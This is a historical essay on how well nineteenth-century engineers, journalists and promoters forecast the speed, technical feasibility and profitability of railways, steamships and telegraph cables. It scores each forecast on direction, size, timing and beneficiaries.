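# How well nineteenth-century observers forecast the effects of railways and telegraphs

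## Railways, telegraphs and how to score an old forecast

Steam railways and electric telegraphs spread across Europe and North America between the 1820s and the 1880s. During those decades many engineers, investors, members of Parliament, clergymen and newspaper editors, along with a few economists, published forecasts of what the two inventions would do. They forecast dividends, the price of coal, the future of the horse, the mixing of social classes and, more than once, the end of war. Historians have since measured many of the effects, so one can now check who was right, and about what. Doing that fairly requires some knowledge of the machines and a few rules for scoring.

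### What the railway replaced

Rails reduce friction, so a horse or an engine can pull far more on a railway than on an ordinary road. English collieries were running horse-drawn wagons on wooden rails in the early seventeenth century. The locomotive, a steam engine small and strong enough to move itself and a train, was new in the nineteenth century. Richard Trevithick, a Cornish mining engineer, built the first one. *The development of the railway network in Britain 1825-1911*, by Shaw-Taylor and You, reports that in 1804 it hauled ten tons of iron and 70 men from a Welsh ironworks at under three miles an hour, and that its weight broke some of the rails.

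The Stockton and Darlington Railway, 27 miles long, opened in north-east England in 1825. It was the first public railway to use steam, though its engine pulled mostly coal, and horses still drew the passenger coaches. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, used locomotives for both passengers and freight, and historians usually date the railway age from it. Its builders had planned mainly for freight and were surprised when passengers brought in 65 percent of its income in the first year. Passengers continued to provide more than half thereafter. Britain had about 125 miles of railway at the end of 1830 and more than 13,000 at the end of 1871. Much of that growth came from the Railway Mania, an investment boom from 1844 to 1847 that was followed by a collapse in share prices.

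For people with money, the railway replaced the stagecoach. The coaches of 1830 were themselves remarkable for their time, running day and night over toll roads at about eight miles an hour. London to Manchester took more than 20 hours by coach, compared with five by train in 1911. The 1911 time overstates how fast early trains were, because trains kept getting faster. Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, used old timetables and straight-line distances to calculate average speeds of 7.8 miles an hour for coaches, 20 for trains in 1850 and 28 for trains in 1910. He argues that without the railway, most third-class passengers would have walked, at perhaps 2.5 miles an hour, or gone by carrier's wagon at the same pace, rather than taken a coach.

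With heavy goods the story is different, because they had left the roads before the railway came. Carrying coal ten miles by road typically doubled its price at the pit, so coal went by river, canal and coastal ship. Bogart, in *The Transport Revolution in Industrializing Britain*, collected fares and freight rates and adjusted them for inflation:

| Load | Means of transport | Approximate date | Price per mile, in shillings of 1700 |
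|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger | Stagecoach | 1800 | 0.21 |
| One passenger | Railway, second class | 1865 | 0.08 |
| One passenger | Railway, third class | 1865 | 0.05 |
| One ton of goods | Road | 1800 | 0.70 |
| One ton of goods | Canal | 1840 | 0.12 |
| One ton of goods | Railway | 1845 | 0.09 |
| One ton of goods | Railway | 1865 | 0.06 |

In the 1840s, sending a ton of goods by rail cost about an eighth of the old road rate but only a quarter less than the canal rate. A railway promoter who compared rail with road could therefore give a much larger figure for the saving than a canal shareholder who compared it with canals, though both figures were accurate.

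### What the telegraph replaced

An electric telegraph sends pulses of current along a wire to a device that turns them into marks on paper, clicks or the swing of a needle. Before it, a message usually travelled only as fast as the person carrying it, though Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* lists homing pigeons and visual signalling networks among the telegraph's predecessors. News of the battle of Lexington, fought on April 19, 1775, took five days to reach New York and 39 to reach England, according to the writer John Steele Gordon in PBS's *Interview Excerpts* on the Atlantic cable.

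In Britain, William Fothergill Cooke and Charles Wheatstone patented a needle telegraph in 1837. In the United States, Samuel Morse sent signals through two miles of wire at Morristown, New Jersey, on January 6, 1838, while a pencil at the other end recorded dots and dashes on a paper tape. He spent years persuading Congress to support the idea, as WETA's *What Hath God Wrought* (2024) describes. Silva notes that a federal grant of $30,000 paid for a forty-mile line between Washington and Baltimore, and on May 24, 1844, Morse used it to send a biblical message to his assistant, Alfred Vail. Vail may deserve more of the credit than he took. Calvert (2026), in *The Electromagnetic Telegraph*, thinks he was responsible for nearly every detail of the working system. From April 1845 the public paid one cent for every four characters, as Scientific American's *First Week of the Telegraph* records,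 so a hundred-character message cost 25 cents.

Telegraph lines were harder to lay under water than on land. A cable from Dover to Calais joined England and France in 1851. The first Atlantic cable came into use in August 1858, on the third attempt. Queen Victoria's message to President Buchanan took sixteen and a half hours to transmit, and the cable failed within a few weeks. A permanent one followed only in 1866. Before then, news of Abraham Lincoln's assassination took 12 days to reach Britain, travelling by wire to Newfoundland, by steamship to Ireland and by wire again to London.

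AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates that even the feeble cable of 1858 represented 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on which earlier trend one extends, but the jump is large under any reasonable choice. However, the historian Gillian Cookson points out in the PBS interviews that most people could never have afforded to send an Atlantic telegram. Merchants and news agencies used the cable, and the public felt its effects through newspapers.

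### Four points

A forecaster can be right in one respect and badly wrong in another, so each forecast gets a separate score on four points. Direction is which way things would change, such as whether coal would become cheaper or more expensive. Size is how much they would change, and timing is how soon. Timing depends on the forecast horizon, which is the time between a forecast and the date by which it was meant to come true. Beneficiaries are the people who would gain or lose.

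Size and timing are easy to confuse, since a change that falls short after ten years may be complete after twenty. The rule is to judge size at the date the forecaster named, and timing by when the predicted change arrived, if it ever did. Where a forecaster gave no date or no amount, the score on that point is left blank and not counted as an error, though the omission makes the forecast less useful.

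An invented case shows how to score a forecast on direction, size, timing and beneficiaries. In 1836, when it costs ten shillings a ton to bring coal to a certain market town, a pamphlet promises that a railway will halve that cost within ten years and that every poor household will benefit. The cost falls to seven shillings by 1846 and reaches five only in 1853. The price households pay for coal falls by just one shilling by 1846, because the merchants keep the other two. The pamphlet is right about direction, but it overestimates the saving by 1846, which is three shillings rather than five. The cost halves seven years later than promised. The pamphlet is mostly wrong about beneficiaries, and a reader who cared about the poor would consider that its most important failure.

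The four points are not equally easy to earn. Miller (2003) compares the early British railways with the computer boom of the 1990s in *railway.com*, published by a free-market think tank, and concludes that in both cases the direction of the effect on productivity was clear but the magnitude was not. If economists with a century and a half of hindsight still argue about the size of the effect, a high score on direction alone cannot count for much. Scores given without a historian's name are editorial judgements, which readers may reasonably dispute.

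### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a town near the market town, and similar to it, had a canal but never got a railway, and its coal carriage fell from ten shillings to nine over the same decade. The railway would then account for only two of the three shillings saved in the market town. The town without a railway serves as a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the technology. But if the canal company cut its rates for fear that a railway would come there too, the comparison understates the railway's effect.

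A forecast can be right about how much something will change but wrong about why. Suppose someone in 1820 had forecast that electricity would cut the time for news to cross the world to a third by 1860. Kaukiainen (2001), in *Shrinking the world*, found that dispatch times did fall to about a third of their 1820 level by 1860, but that the improvement was well under way before the electric telegraph. On most routes, these earlier improvements saved more days than the telegraph did afterwards.

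Economic historians have a standard way of putting a number on the difference a railway made. The social saving is the extra cost of moving the same goods and people without railways, usually given as a share of national income. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, writes it as a simple product:

Social saving = (price without the innovation − price with it) × quantity bought with it

If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. The economist Robert Fogel devised this measure in the early 1960s to test the common belief that railways had been indispensable to American growth. He saw that universal use is little evidence of this. If trains had been slightly cheaper than canal boats and otherwise identical, they would have taken all the traffic but hardly mattered to the economy. Forecasts that everyone would use the railway should therefore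 be scored separately from forecasts that it would make the country rich.

The formula's result depends heavily on the assumed price without the innovation. Fogel's data imply a saving of more than a third of American national income in 1890 if wagons were the only alternative to railways, but the saving on farm produce moving between regions was about 1 percent if canals were the alternative. Leunig's *Time is Money* reports estimates for passenger travel in England and Wales in 1865 that range from about 2 percent of national income to nearly 6, depending on whether a first-class railway seat is treated as equivalent to a seat inside a stagecoach or to a privately hired carriage.

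The formula also wrongly assumes that people would have made every journey at the old price. Britain's railways carried more than 300 million passenger journeys in 1870, and Shaw-Taylor and You observe that feeding enough coach horses for that many would have taken up a large part of the country's land. Economists prefer to measure consumer surplus, which counts an extra journey only for what it was worth to the traveller. Leunig calculates that if coach travel cost eight times as much as rail, and each 1 percent rise in price cut travel by 1.3 percent, the social saving would be four and a half times the actual gain to passengers.

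Social saving also gives one total for a whole country, so it does little to show who benefits. Market access is better for that. A county's market access is the sum of the markets it could sell to, with larger markets counting for more and each market counting for less the more it costs to ship goods there. A new line hundreds of miles away can raise a county's market access. Such a line can also hurt a river town that used to face no outside competition for its local customers.

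Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, applied the measure to American manufacturing. Counties whose access rose by one standard deviation more than others between 1860 and 1880 had 20 percent more growth in productivity, defined as the value of output minus the cost of inputs. They also estimated that, without any railways, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower with the population held fixed, on top of the 2.7 percent loss that Fogel had found in direct transport costs. If the population would also have been smaller without railways, which is plausible for a nation of immigrants, the loss comes to 27 percent.

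They also show that social saving can understate the gain from railways, although Fogel treated it as an upper limit. Where factories had been using too little labour and material, cheaper transport led them to expand, and the extra output was worth more than it cost to produce, a gain the social saving formula leaves out. Because the estimates differ so much, a forecast of the size of the effect can be scored reliably only if it falls well outside their whole range or concerns something narrower than the national economy, such as the receipts of one line.

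### Which forecasts survive

The old forecasts that people still quote are an unrepresentative sample, because people repeat the ones that were strikingly right or comically wrong and rarely the dull, roughly accurate ones. Some of the most popular quotations are doubtful or invented. In the PBS interviews, for example, the engineer Donard DeCogan says that George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, declared an Atlantic cable impossible because the pressure of the deep sea would squeeze the electricity out of it, but he gives no date or document for the claim.

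Many other forecasts were advertising. Promoters issued railway prospectuses to sell shares, and the revenue estimates often came from a traffic taker, whom the promoter hired to count existing road traffic and estimate what the planned line would earn. These estimates are evidence of what promoters thought investors would believe, which may differ from what the promoters believed. Over a third of the mileage that Parliament authorised between 1844 and 1847 remained unbuilt, so the forecasts for those lines cannot be checked against results. Scoring only the lines that opened probably makes promoters look more accurate than they were, since the weakest schemes were the least likely to be built.

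Other forecasts are too vague to score. In April 1838 *The American Biblical Repository* reviewed Morse's telegraph, in a passage reproduced on the website United States Early Radio History. The reviewer wrote that if the device succeeded, its effects on society would be "greater than the imagination of the most sanguine can now distinctly conceive". The forecast doesn't specify any effect, when it would happen or who would gain, so almost any later history would have borne it out.

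Each forecast in the following chapters comes from a datable text, makes a checkable claim, and concerns an outcome that historians have studied. These criteria make the sample neither random nor unbiased. Requiring a dated text favours people who had access to a printing press or a seat in Parliament. Requiring a checkable claim favours engineers and promoters, who dealt in numbers, over preachers and poets, and the need for later research tilts the selection towards Britain and the United States. Nobody can therefore work out from these cases what share of Victorian forecasts came true. Modern researchers on forecast accuracy avoid this problem by collecting predictions before anyone knows the result. It is too late to do that for the Victorians, so it is safer to compare the cases with one another, for example the same forecaster on two questions or two forecasters on the same line.

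## Would they work? Doubts about speed, safety and ocean cables

Forecasts about whether the machines would work are the easiest to check, because the speed of a train or the number of words a cable transmitted can be measured without a counterfactual. In the winter of 1824–25, while the promoters of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway were preparing their case for Parliament, informed writers disagreed widely about how fast a locomotive could go.

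### Twenty miles an hour

Charles Maclaren, the editor of *The Scotsman*, expected trains to run at about 20 miles an hour. In articles published in December 1824, he argued that friction between wheel and rail hardly increases with speed, while the drag of water on a barge increases steeply, so a railway's advantage over a canal is greater at higher speeds.

The *Quarterly Review*, a Tory journal, took the opposite view in March 1825. Its anonymous reviewer supported the Liverpool line but ridiculed anyone who promised passengers 18 or 20 miles an hour. Adams's *Notes on Railroad Accidents* reprints the passage, in which the reviewer thought people would as soon be "fired off upon one of Congreve's ricochet rockets" as ride at that speed, though "their property perhaps they may trust" to such a machine. The reviewer hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour. Adams,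 who had investigated accidents as a railway commissioner in Massachusetts, considered the criticism perfectly reasonable in the circumstances.

Nicholas Wood, a colliery engineer, knew far more about locomotives than either writer. He had watched them at work for nearly eleven years, and his own tests showed that an engine with four-foot wheels could manage six miles an hour. In *A practical treatise on rail-roads, and interior communication in general* (1825), he dismissed talk of 12 to 20 miles an hour as the "ridiculous expectations" of the "enthusiastic speculist", partly because he feared that such "nonsense" would put people off adopting the engines. He badly underestimated how much locomotives would improve, although he described them as still in their infancy and expected them eventually to carry goods much faster than horses could on canals.

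A train exceeded the lower end of his range within months. When the Stockton and Darlington line opened in September 1825, people expected four to six miles an hour, and a man on horseback rode ahead with a flag. *Railway Adventures and Anecdotes*, a Victorian collection, tells how George Stephenson, the line's engineer, ordered the rider out of the way on a favourable stretch and took the engine up to 12 miles an hour and then 15.

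The decisive test came at Rainhill, near Liverpool, in October 1829. The directors of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway offered £500 for an engine that could pull three times its own weight at ten miles an hour. The Spectator of December 5 reported a top speed of 32 miles an hour. According to Steamindex's *Nicholas Wood*, Wood was one of the judges. He later revised his treatise. By 1840 trains were covering the thirty-odd miles from Manchester to Liverpool in little more than an hour. Leunig puts the average speed of British trains in 1850 at 20 miles an hour.

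| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maclaren, 1824: about 20 miles an hour | Right | Right for ordinary trains, low for the fastest | No date given | Travellers as well as traders: right |
| *Quarterly Review*, 1825: passengers will refuse to ride at 18 or 20 | Wrong | Wrong | No date given | Goods rather than people: wrong |
| Wood, 1825: faster than canal horses, but not 12 to 20 | Right | Far too low | "Ultimately", so no date | Commerce: right, but he missed the passengers |

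Maclaren's newspaper, *The Scotsman*, did less well when it forecast costs. *The Spectator* reprinted its calculation, which assumed a speed of 20 miles an hour and a fare of one shilling for 15 miles. On those terms London to York would take ten hours and cost 14 shillings, compared with 23 hours and £3 by mail coach. The fare was only a little optimistic, since in 1844 Parliament required railways to run at least one daily train at a penny a mile, a quarter more than *The Scotsman* had assumed. But the law required those trains to average only 12 miles an hour, and in the 1840s fast trains usually did not have such cheap seats.

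The *Quarterly* reviewer had also questioned the safety of railways, and this concern was more reasonable than his rocket comparison suggests. A locomotive killed William Huskisson, a member of Parliament and former minister, on the day the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened. Adams observed that such disasters often led to better precautions. But the reviewer wrongly assumed that danger would keep people away. Passengers provided most of the line's income from its first year.

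### Lardner and the Atlantic steamship

Dionysius Lardner's mistake about steamships is better known than Wood's about trains, though people usually retell it inaccurately. Lardner was an Irish clergyman who made his living explaining science to the public. *Songs from the Age of Steam* counts seven editions of his book on the steam engine in the 1830s. In 1834 he offered the physicist Michael Faraday a lecture on the "progress & prospects of locomotion", with "very beautiful models" (*Dionysius Lardner to Faraday 5 October 1834*). He later studied railway traffic, and Odlyzko (2010) calls him the "reticent Cassandra" of the Railway Mania in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*.

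According to newspaper accounts, Dionysius Lardner said in Liverpool in December 1835 that one might as well talk of a voyage to the moon as of steaming directly between Liverpool and New York. In August 1836 he made the same case in Bristol, where shipwrights were already building the *Great Western* for a direct voyage to New York.

He argued that a steamer has to carry all its coal, which takes up room and adds weight. According to reports of the Bristol speech, he imagined a ship of 1,600 tons with engines of 400 horsepower. He reckoned it would need 1,348 tons of coal, and another 400 tons brought the load to 1,748, more than the ship could bear. He put the longest practicable run at 2,080 miles, which was about enough for the crossing from western Ireland to Newfoundland but far too little for Bristol to New York. Others also favoured the short crossing. A steamship company's prospectus,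 reprinted in *Steam Navigation*, promised to reduce the ocean passage "to the smallest possible distance" so that its vessels would carry less fuel. It added that an eminent engine-maker would take no payment until the voyage had succeeded.

On April 23, 1838, the *Sirius*, from Cork, and the *Great Western*, from Bristol, both reached New York. The *Sirius* held the transatlantic speed record for about eight hours, until the *Great Western* arrived after fourteen and a half days at sea, according to Invention & Technology's *The Annihilation Of Time And Space*. The article also mentions an earlier crossing by the American ship *Savannah*, which had a steam engine aboard, but this was more a publicity stunt than a serious service. By 1842, Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Steam Navigation* was describing lines of steamers crossing the ocean "in almost every direction".

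Lardner's own book contained the information for a better forecast. *The Steam Engine Familiarly Explained and Illustrated* gives a marine boiler's coal consumption as ten pounds per horsepower per hour. At that rate, a 400-horsepower engine burns about 43 tons a day, or roughly 620 tons in the time the *Great Western* took to cross the Atlantic. The 1,348 tons in his Bristol speech would have lasted a month, so he must have allowed for a much slower ship, a very large reserve, or both.

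The book also shows how fast engines were improving. Mine owners in Cornwall published monthly figures on how much water their pumping engines raised with a bushel of coal. The best engine in December 1826 lifted 47 million pounds by one foot. In 1835 another lifted 125 million, about 2.7 times as much, in a trial before witnesses. Engineers could not simply copy these designs for ships, because the pumping engines were heavy and stationary and because salt water left a crust in ships' boilers. Even so, someone who had just printed those figures had good reason to expect that the ships of 1838 would need less coal than the ships of 1835.

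Lardner also gave too little weight to a ship's size. If every dimension of a ship is doubled, its hold becomes eight times larger, but the hull surface that drags through the water becomes only four times larger. A bigger ship can therefore carry enough fuel for more days. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer behind the *Great Western*, relied on this, and it would have helped him even if engines had stopped improving.

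Lecturing in New York in 1841, Lardner replied that he had judged the engines of 1835. That was true, but it doesn't justify his forecast, because investors wanted to know what a ship still being built would be able to do. Forecasters often make this mistake with rapidly improving technology. They carefully measure what it can do today, then use that to judge whether it can handle a task it will face only in a few years.

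The journals disagreed about what Lardner had denied. In March 1853, Scientific American's *Scientific Papers* said that he had always thought the crossing practicable and doubted only that it could pay without a government subsidy. That August, Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* repeated that the claim that he had called it impossible "is not true". The Spectator replied in December by citing the sixth edition of his book, where he had hoped to teach the projectors about the "mechanical obstacles" to an unbroken voyage between London and New York. Scientific American was relying on a later edition. By about 1840, in *The Steam Engine Explained and Illustrated*, Lardner was calling long ocean voyages a question "not of practicability, but merely of profit".

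The fairest reading is that he never ruled out crossing the Atlantic by steam, but did rule out a direct voyage on mechanical grounds, and fell back on the commercial argument when ships proved him wrong less than two years later. The commercial argument held up well, since Britain's Cunard line and the Collins line in the United States both depended on government money for carrying the mail.

### An Admiralty with no need of telegraphs

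Some inventions were refused as unnecessary rather than unworkable. In 1816 Francis Ronalds, a young London experimenter, strung eight miles of wire in his garden at Hammersmith and sent signals through it with static electricity. Clockwork dials at the two ends turned in step, and each signal indicated the letter showing at that moment. Ronalds offered the invention to the Admiralty. John Barrow, one of its secretaries, replied that "telegraphs of any kind are now wholly unnecessary" and that the Navy would adopt none but the one it already had.

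In 1816 "telegraph" meant a chain of hilltop stations that relayed visual signals. The war with Napoleon had ended the year before and the Admiralty expected little urgent news, so Barrow was forecasting demand. He was wrong, but the first commercial electric telegraphs were still two decades away, and the Admiralty kept its visual line to Portsmouth, which was useless in fog, until 1847. It is uncertain whether Ronalds's system would have worked over that distance, since static charge leaks away easily in damp weather. Scholars usually attribute the *Quarterly Review* article of 1825 to Barrow as well, which would make him the source of two of the best-known misjudgements of the period.

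### Why signals blur in a long cable

The Atlantic cable raised a harder technical question, and the expert who expected trouble had the better theory. A submarine cable is a copper wire inside a layer of insulation, which in the 1850s was gutta-percha, a natural latex. The wire and the surrounding sea water store electric charge across the insulation, like the two plates of a capacitor. When an operator connects a battery, the current has to charge the cable before much of it emerges at the far end. When the operator disconnects the battery, the stored charge takes time to drain. A sharp pulse therefore arrives as a long swell, and if the next pulse follows too soon, the two swells run together.

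A longer wire resists the current more and also has more charge to store. Both grow in proportion to length, so the delay grows with their product:

delay ∝ (resistance per mile) × (capacitance per mile) × (length)²

In 1855 William Thomson, a professor at Glasgow who later became Lord Kelvin, published a theory that, for cables of equal thickness, signalling speed falls with the square of the length. *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* (Hunt, 2020) describes how he applied it. A 300-mile cable under the Black Sea carried at most five words a minute. An Atlantic cable of the same thickness would be six times as long and thirty-six times as slow, carrying about one word every seven minutes. Matching even the Black Sea speed would require wire and insulation six times as thick, using thirty-six times as much material per mile.

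Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, called this law of squares "a fiction of the schools". In his tests, signals took 0.08 seconds to appear after 83 miles of wire, 0.79 seconds after 498 miles and 1.42 seconds after 1,020 miles. When he doubled the length from 500 miles to about 1,000, the number of pulses he could send in a given time fell from 350 to 270, whereas the law seemed to imply a fall to fewer than 90. He also reported that a larger conductor increased the delay.

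Thomson replied that Whitehouse's measurements were sound but did not test the theory. When a current first becomes detectable depends on the battery and the receiver, and regular pulses are easier to send than the uneven ones that spell words. Whitehouse had also made his "larger" conductor by joining three separately insulated wires, which lowers the resistance but multiplies the surface that stores charge. In a single thick wire, the lower resistance outweighs the effect of the extra surface. Even Faraday got this wrong in public in 1857, which delighted the cable's promoters.

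But Thomson had been wrong too, and in 1856 he conceded that bad instruments, not the cable, had slowed the Black Sea line. He now calculated that, with good equipment, an ordinary cable could carry a letter across the Atlantic every three and a half seconds, or roughly three words a minute. Whitehouse promised investors seven words a minute, and Morse had spoken of ten. Thomson joined the company's board that December, and Whitehouse, its salaried electrician, stood to share in its profits, so neither was a disinterested forecaster any longer.

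The company chose a thin cable, with 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile. Whitehouse often gets the blame for this, but Hunt shows that he had asked for thicker insulation and three more months of testing. Cyrus Field, the American businessman behind the project, answered "Pooh, nonsense". Field had promised to have the cable working by the summer of 1857, with £350,000 in capital. Brunel reportedly thought the job would cost £2 million, close to what it eventually cost.

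The first test through the entire cable took place in July 1857, while it was still coiled aboard two ships in an Irish harbour. Twenty words took sixteen minutes to pass through its 2,500 miles. Under the law of squares, the 2,000 miles to be laid would have carried about two words a minute. Thomson's revised figure was closest to this rate, Whitehouse's was further off, and Morse's was much further off.

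The cable laid in August 1858 failed within about a month because its insulation gave way. Hot sun had softened the gutta-percha insulation in 1857, letting the copper conductor sink off centre in places, and months of storage, cutting and splicing probably did further damage. Whitehouse sent his signals with huge induction coils, and the company dismissed him less than two weeks after the first messages. Hunt thinks Whitehouse deserved a substantial share of the blame, but not almost all of it.

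The 1858 failure did not prove either man right about signal speed, because a leaking cable is weak evidence of how a sound one would behave. The 1857 test is better evidence for Thomson, and the 1866 cable is better still. It had nearly three times as much copper per mile as the 1858 cable and carried about eight words a minute.

### Quotations without a source

No one has shown that any of these people said trains would suffocate their passengers. In a popular quotation, Lardner declares that people travelling at high speed would be unable to breathe and would die. Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* says he warned that passengers would asphyxiate in tunnels, but cites no book or speech. Smoke in a tunnel would have been a sensible worry, but the claim about speed is hard to reconcile with what he published. In a passage of 1840 quoted in Tring Local History Museum's *Development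 of the Steam Locomotive (I.)*, he marvelled that trains with hundreds of passengers ran from Manchester to Liverpool in little more than an hour, as "a matter of daily and almost hourly occurrence". *Dionysius Lardner* also says he claimed that water resistance would stop an Atlantic steamer, but omits his argument about coal.

According to an often-repeated story, a Bavarian royal medical board warned in the 1830s that rapid motion would give passengers, and even onlookers, a brain disease called *delirium furiosum*, and recommended a high fence along the track. The sociologist Bernward Joerges looked for the report in the 1990s and found many retellings but no original. The story seems to have spread through histories written about half a century after Germany's first steam railway opened in 1835.

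A letter to President Jackson attributed to Martin Van Buren, then governor of New York, is almost certainly a fabrication. In the letter, dated January 31, 1829, Van Buren supposedly complains that railway engines set fire to crops and that God never meant people to travel at the "breakneck speed" of 15 miles an hour. But Jackson did not become president until March of that year, and no American railway was yet carrying passengers by steam. The letter circulated widely in the twentieth century, often among people arguing against government protection for old industries.

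Fear of speed was older than the railway, if another story in *Railway Adventures and Anecdotes* is true. Friends advised the future Lord Campbell to break his coach journey from Scotland at York, saying that several through passengers had died of apoplexy from travelling at eight miles an hour. The book appeared long after the event, so this is also weak evidence.

Victorian writers also ridiculed the doubters. In a passage reproduced on The Victorian Web, the novelist Charles Reade mocked both a "Heavy Review" that bet on the Thames against the Woolwich railway and squires who feared that smoke would kill their partridges. Satire like this and the later fabrications make scepticism look like ignorance. They draw attention away from sceptics such as Thomson, whose warning about long cables rested on a sound theory, and Brunel, who doubted that £350,000 would be enough. They also make Lardner's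 error look too stupid for a modern expert to repeat, although he was a well-informed man using out-of-date measurements.

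## Traffic and profit forecasts for British railways, 1836 to 1875

By the mid-1830s most informed people accepted that trains would run, but they still disagreed about whether railways would be profitable. Promoters had to persuade Parliament that their lines would be, because only an Act could force landowners to sell. A committee on a railway bill had to report on 23 points, and the twentieth was whether revenue would cover the running costs and leave a profit. Odlyzko suggests that members worried less about shareholders than about landowners, who might be left with abandoned earthworks in front of their mansions. The hearings produced many dated forecasts of specific sums, which can be checked against the companies' later accounts.

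### Two booms in railway shares

British investors rushed into railway shares twice. In the mid-1830s Parliament authorised 59 new railways with a nominal capital of £36.4 million, according to Campbell and Turner's *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (2015). Share prices soon fell, and shareholders had to keep paying instalments through years of depression and high interest rates.

Investors who kept their shares did fairly well. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, follows the owner of a single £50 share in the London and South Western Railway who also bought every new share offered. By the end of 1843 this investor had paid in £95 10s and held shares worth £172. A year later the dividends came to 9.7 percent a year on the money invested, while government bonds yielded 3 percent. The company was more profitable than most. Dividends across 52 established railways were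 4.3 percent in early 1843, less than half of what promoters had promised, but they were rising. By 1845 the public looked back on the boom as a success.

The second boom, the Railway Mania, was much bigger. Parliament authorised 805 miles of line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, although Britain had only 2,240 miles in service at the end of 1844. Spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, nearly as much as the national government's entire budget. By the end of 1849 an index of railway share prices had fallen 64 percent from its 1845 peak. Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York and North Midland, which had fallen from £120 to £20.

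The promoters' traffic takers used much the same method in both booms, so comparing the two shows when it worked and when it failed.

### From coaches to dividends

Constantine Moorsom, a secretary of the London and Birmingham Railway, devised this method of forecasting railway traffic in 1832, for that company's hearings. Observers recorded what passed chosen points on the road, day and night, usually for two weeks. They counted a four-horse coach as ten passengers and a two-horse coach as eight. The traffic taker doubled the passenger total, on the theory that a quicker and cheaper journey would attract new travellers, and multiplied it by the distance and the fare, usually two pence a mile. He counted goods only if they already went some distance by road in the right direction. He did not double them, and he priced them at railway rates, which were well below road rates. He generally ignored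 people who walked or used their own vehicles.

Promoters then subtracted running costs, most often a third of revenue, to forecast profit. They assumed that traffic would reach the forecast level within about a year of opening and stay there permanently.

Take an invented line 50 miles long, beside a road that carries 30 four-horse coaches a day:

- 30 coaches × 10 passengers = 300 a day, doubled to 600.
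- 600 passengers × 50 miles × 2 pence = 60,000 pence, or £250 a day and £91,250 a year.
- Road goods add £28,750, which brings revenue to £120,000.
- Running costs take a third, leaving a profit of £80,000.
- If the line costs £800,000 to build, it will pay 10 percent.

The assumption that a railway would double the coach traffic had the weakest basis. Henry Booth, treasurer of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, had testified that coaches between the two towns had carried 450 passengers a day and that the trains carried about 1,200. Richard Creed, another secretary of the London and Birmingham, concluded that his own line could count on at least twice the coach traffic. Parliament passed the London and Birmingham's bill, and later promoters cited the doubling as a precedent. The allowance for running costs also had little basis. The engineer of the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway justified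 his one-third allowance mainly by noting that other promoters had used it.

### Six railways, 1836 and 1843

The railway historian M. C. Reed compared the 1836 estimates for six lines with their results in 1843. His work appeared in 1975, and Odlyzko adds up the six lines as follows:

| | Estimate, 1836 | Result, 1843 | Result as share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of construction | £5,686,900 | £11,596,900 | 204% |
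| Passenger revenue | £612,600 | £553,700 | 90% |
| Goods revenue | £433,400 | £287,100 | 66% |
| Total revenue | £1,046,000 | £840,800 | 80% |
| Working expenses | £460,500 | £320,200 | 70% |
| Profit | £585,400 | £520,300 | 89% |

Promoters had promised a profit of £585,400 on a construction cost of £5,686,900, a return of 10.3 percent. Shareholders and lenders got £520,300 on £11,596,900, a return of 4.5 percent. If the profit had matched the forecast and only the cost had doubled, the return would still have been just 5 percent. The engineers' cost estimates therefore accounted for far more of the shortfall than the traffic takers' forecasts.

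Revenue on the individual lines ranged from 60 to 106 percent of the estimate, and two lines exceeded it. The six lines accounted for about a sixth of the capital in British railways at the time, a fair but not a large sample. Their promoters had been more cautious than most about working expenses, which they estimated at 44 percent of revenue. The actual figure was 38 percent, so profit held up better against the estimates than revenue did.

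### Errors that cancelled

Reed stopped at 1843 because a wave of mergers soon made individual lines hard to follow. Odlyzko extends the comparison to 1845 by inference. Revenue per mile across the industry rose 13.5 percent between 1843 and 1845, and he assumes that the six lines gained at least 15 percent, which would have brought them to about 92 percent of their estimates. The Birmingham and Gloucester did worst, but its forecast had assumed a connection to Bristol that did not yet exist. When the connection opened, the line's traffic rose 67 percent in a year. Odlyzko concludes that by 1845 the forecasts of the 1830s were accurate to within 5 or 10 percent, which he considers better than modern planners manage for large transport projects.

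He credits this to luck. Passenger revenue is the number of passengers multiplied by the average journey and the fare per mile, and the traffic takers were wrong about all three. On the Edinburgh and Glasgow, in the first half of 1843, there were 50 percent more passengers than the 1838 estimate had allowed for. But they travelled 23.3 miles on average instead of 29, and paid 1.31 pence a mile instead of two:

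1.50 × 0.80 × 0.655 = 0.79

The three errors together left passenger revenue for that half-year at 79 percent of the estimate. The company's total receipts reached 93 percent in 1844–45.

Even this overstates the traffic takers' skill. They expected traffic to reach their figures within about a year of opening and forecast no growth afterwards. Because traffic did grow, it was bound to match most of their figures eventually, and 1845 happens to be close to when it did. Under the rule that the size of a forecast is judged at the date the forecaster gave, Reed's 80 percent is the better score, and even that may be generous for lines that had been open for several years.

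The directors of the London and South Western raised a reasonable estimate too far. In 1837, worried, they asked William Chaplin, a coach operator, to count the coach traffic again. His count implied revenue of £354,935 a year, and receipts in 1845 came very close to that. But the directors had added other sources of income and announced "the absolute certainty" of at least £402,654, which the line had still not earned in 1846.

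Hardly anyone at the time noticed how close the revenue forecasts had been. People instead repeated that "traffic has exceeded the most sanguine expectations", which was true of passenger numbers. The Midland Railway carried 1.81 million passengers in 1845, while the estimates for the three lines that formed it had totalled 551,000. But the passengers were making short, cheap journeys, and revenue was roughly as forecast. Investors who confused passenger numbers with revenue treated a traffic taker's forecast as the minimum they could expect. One Irish company advertised in 1844 that its line would pay about 9 percent on the usual assumption that traffic would double, or 12 percent if it trebled, "which there is no doubt will ultimately be the case".

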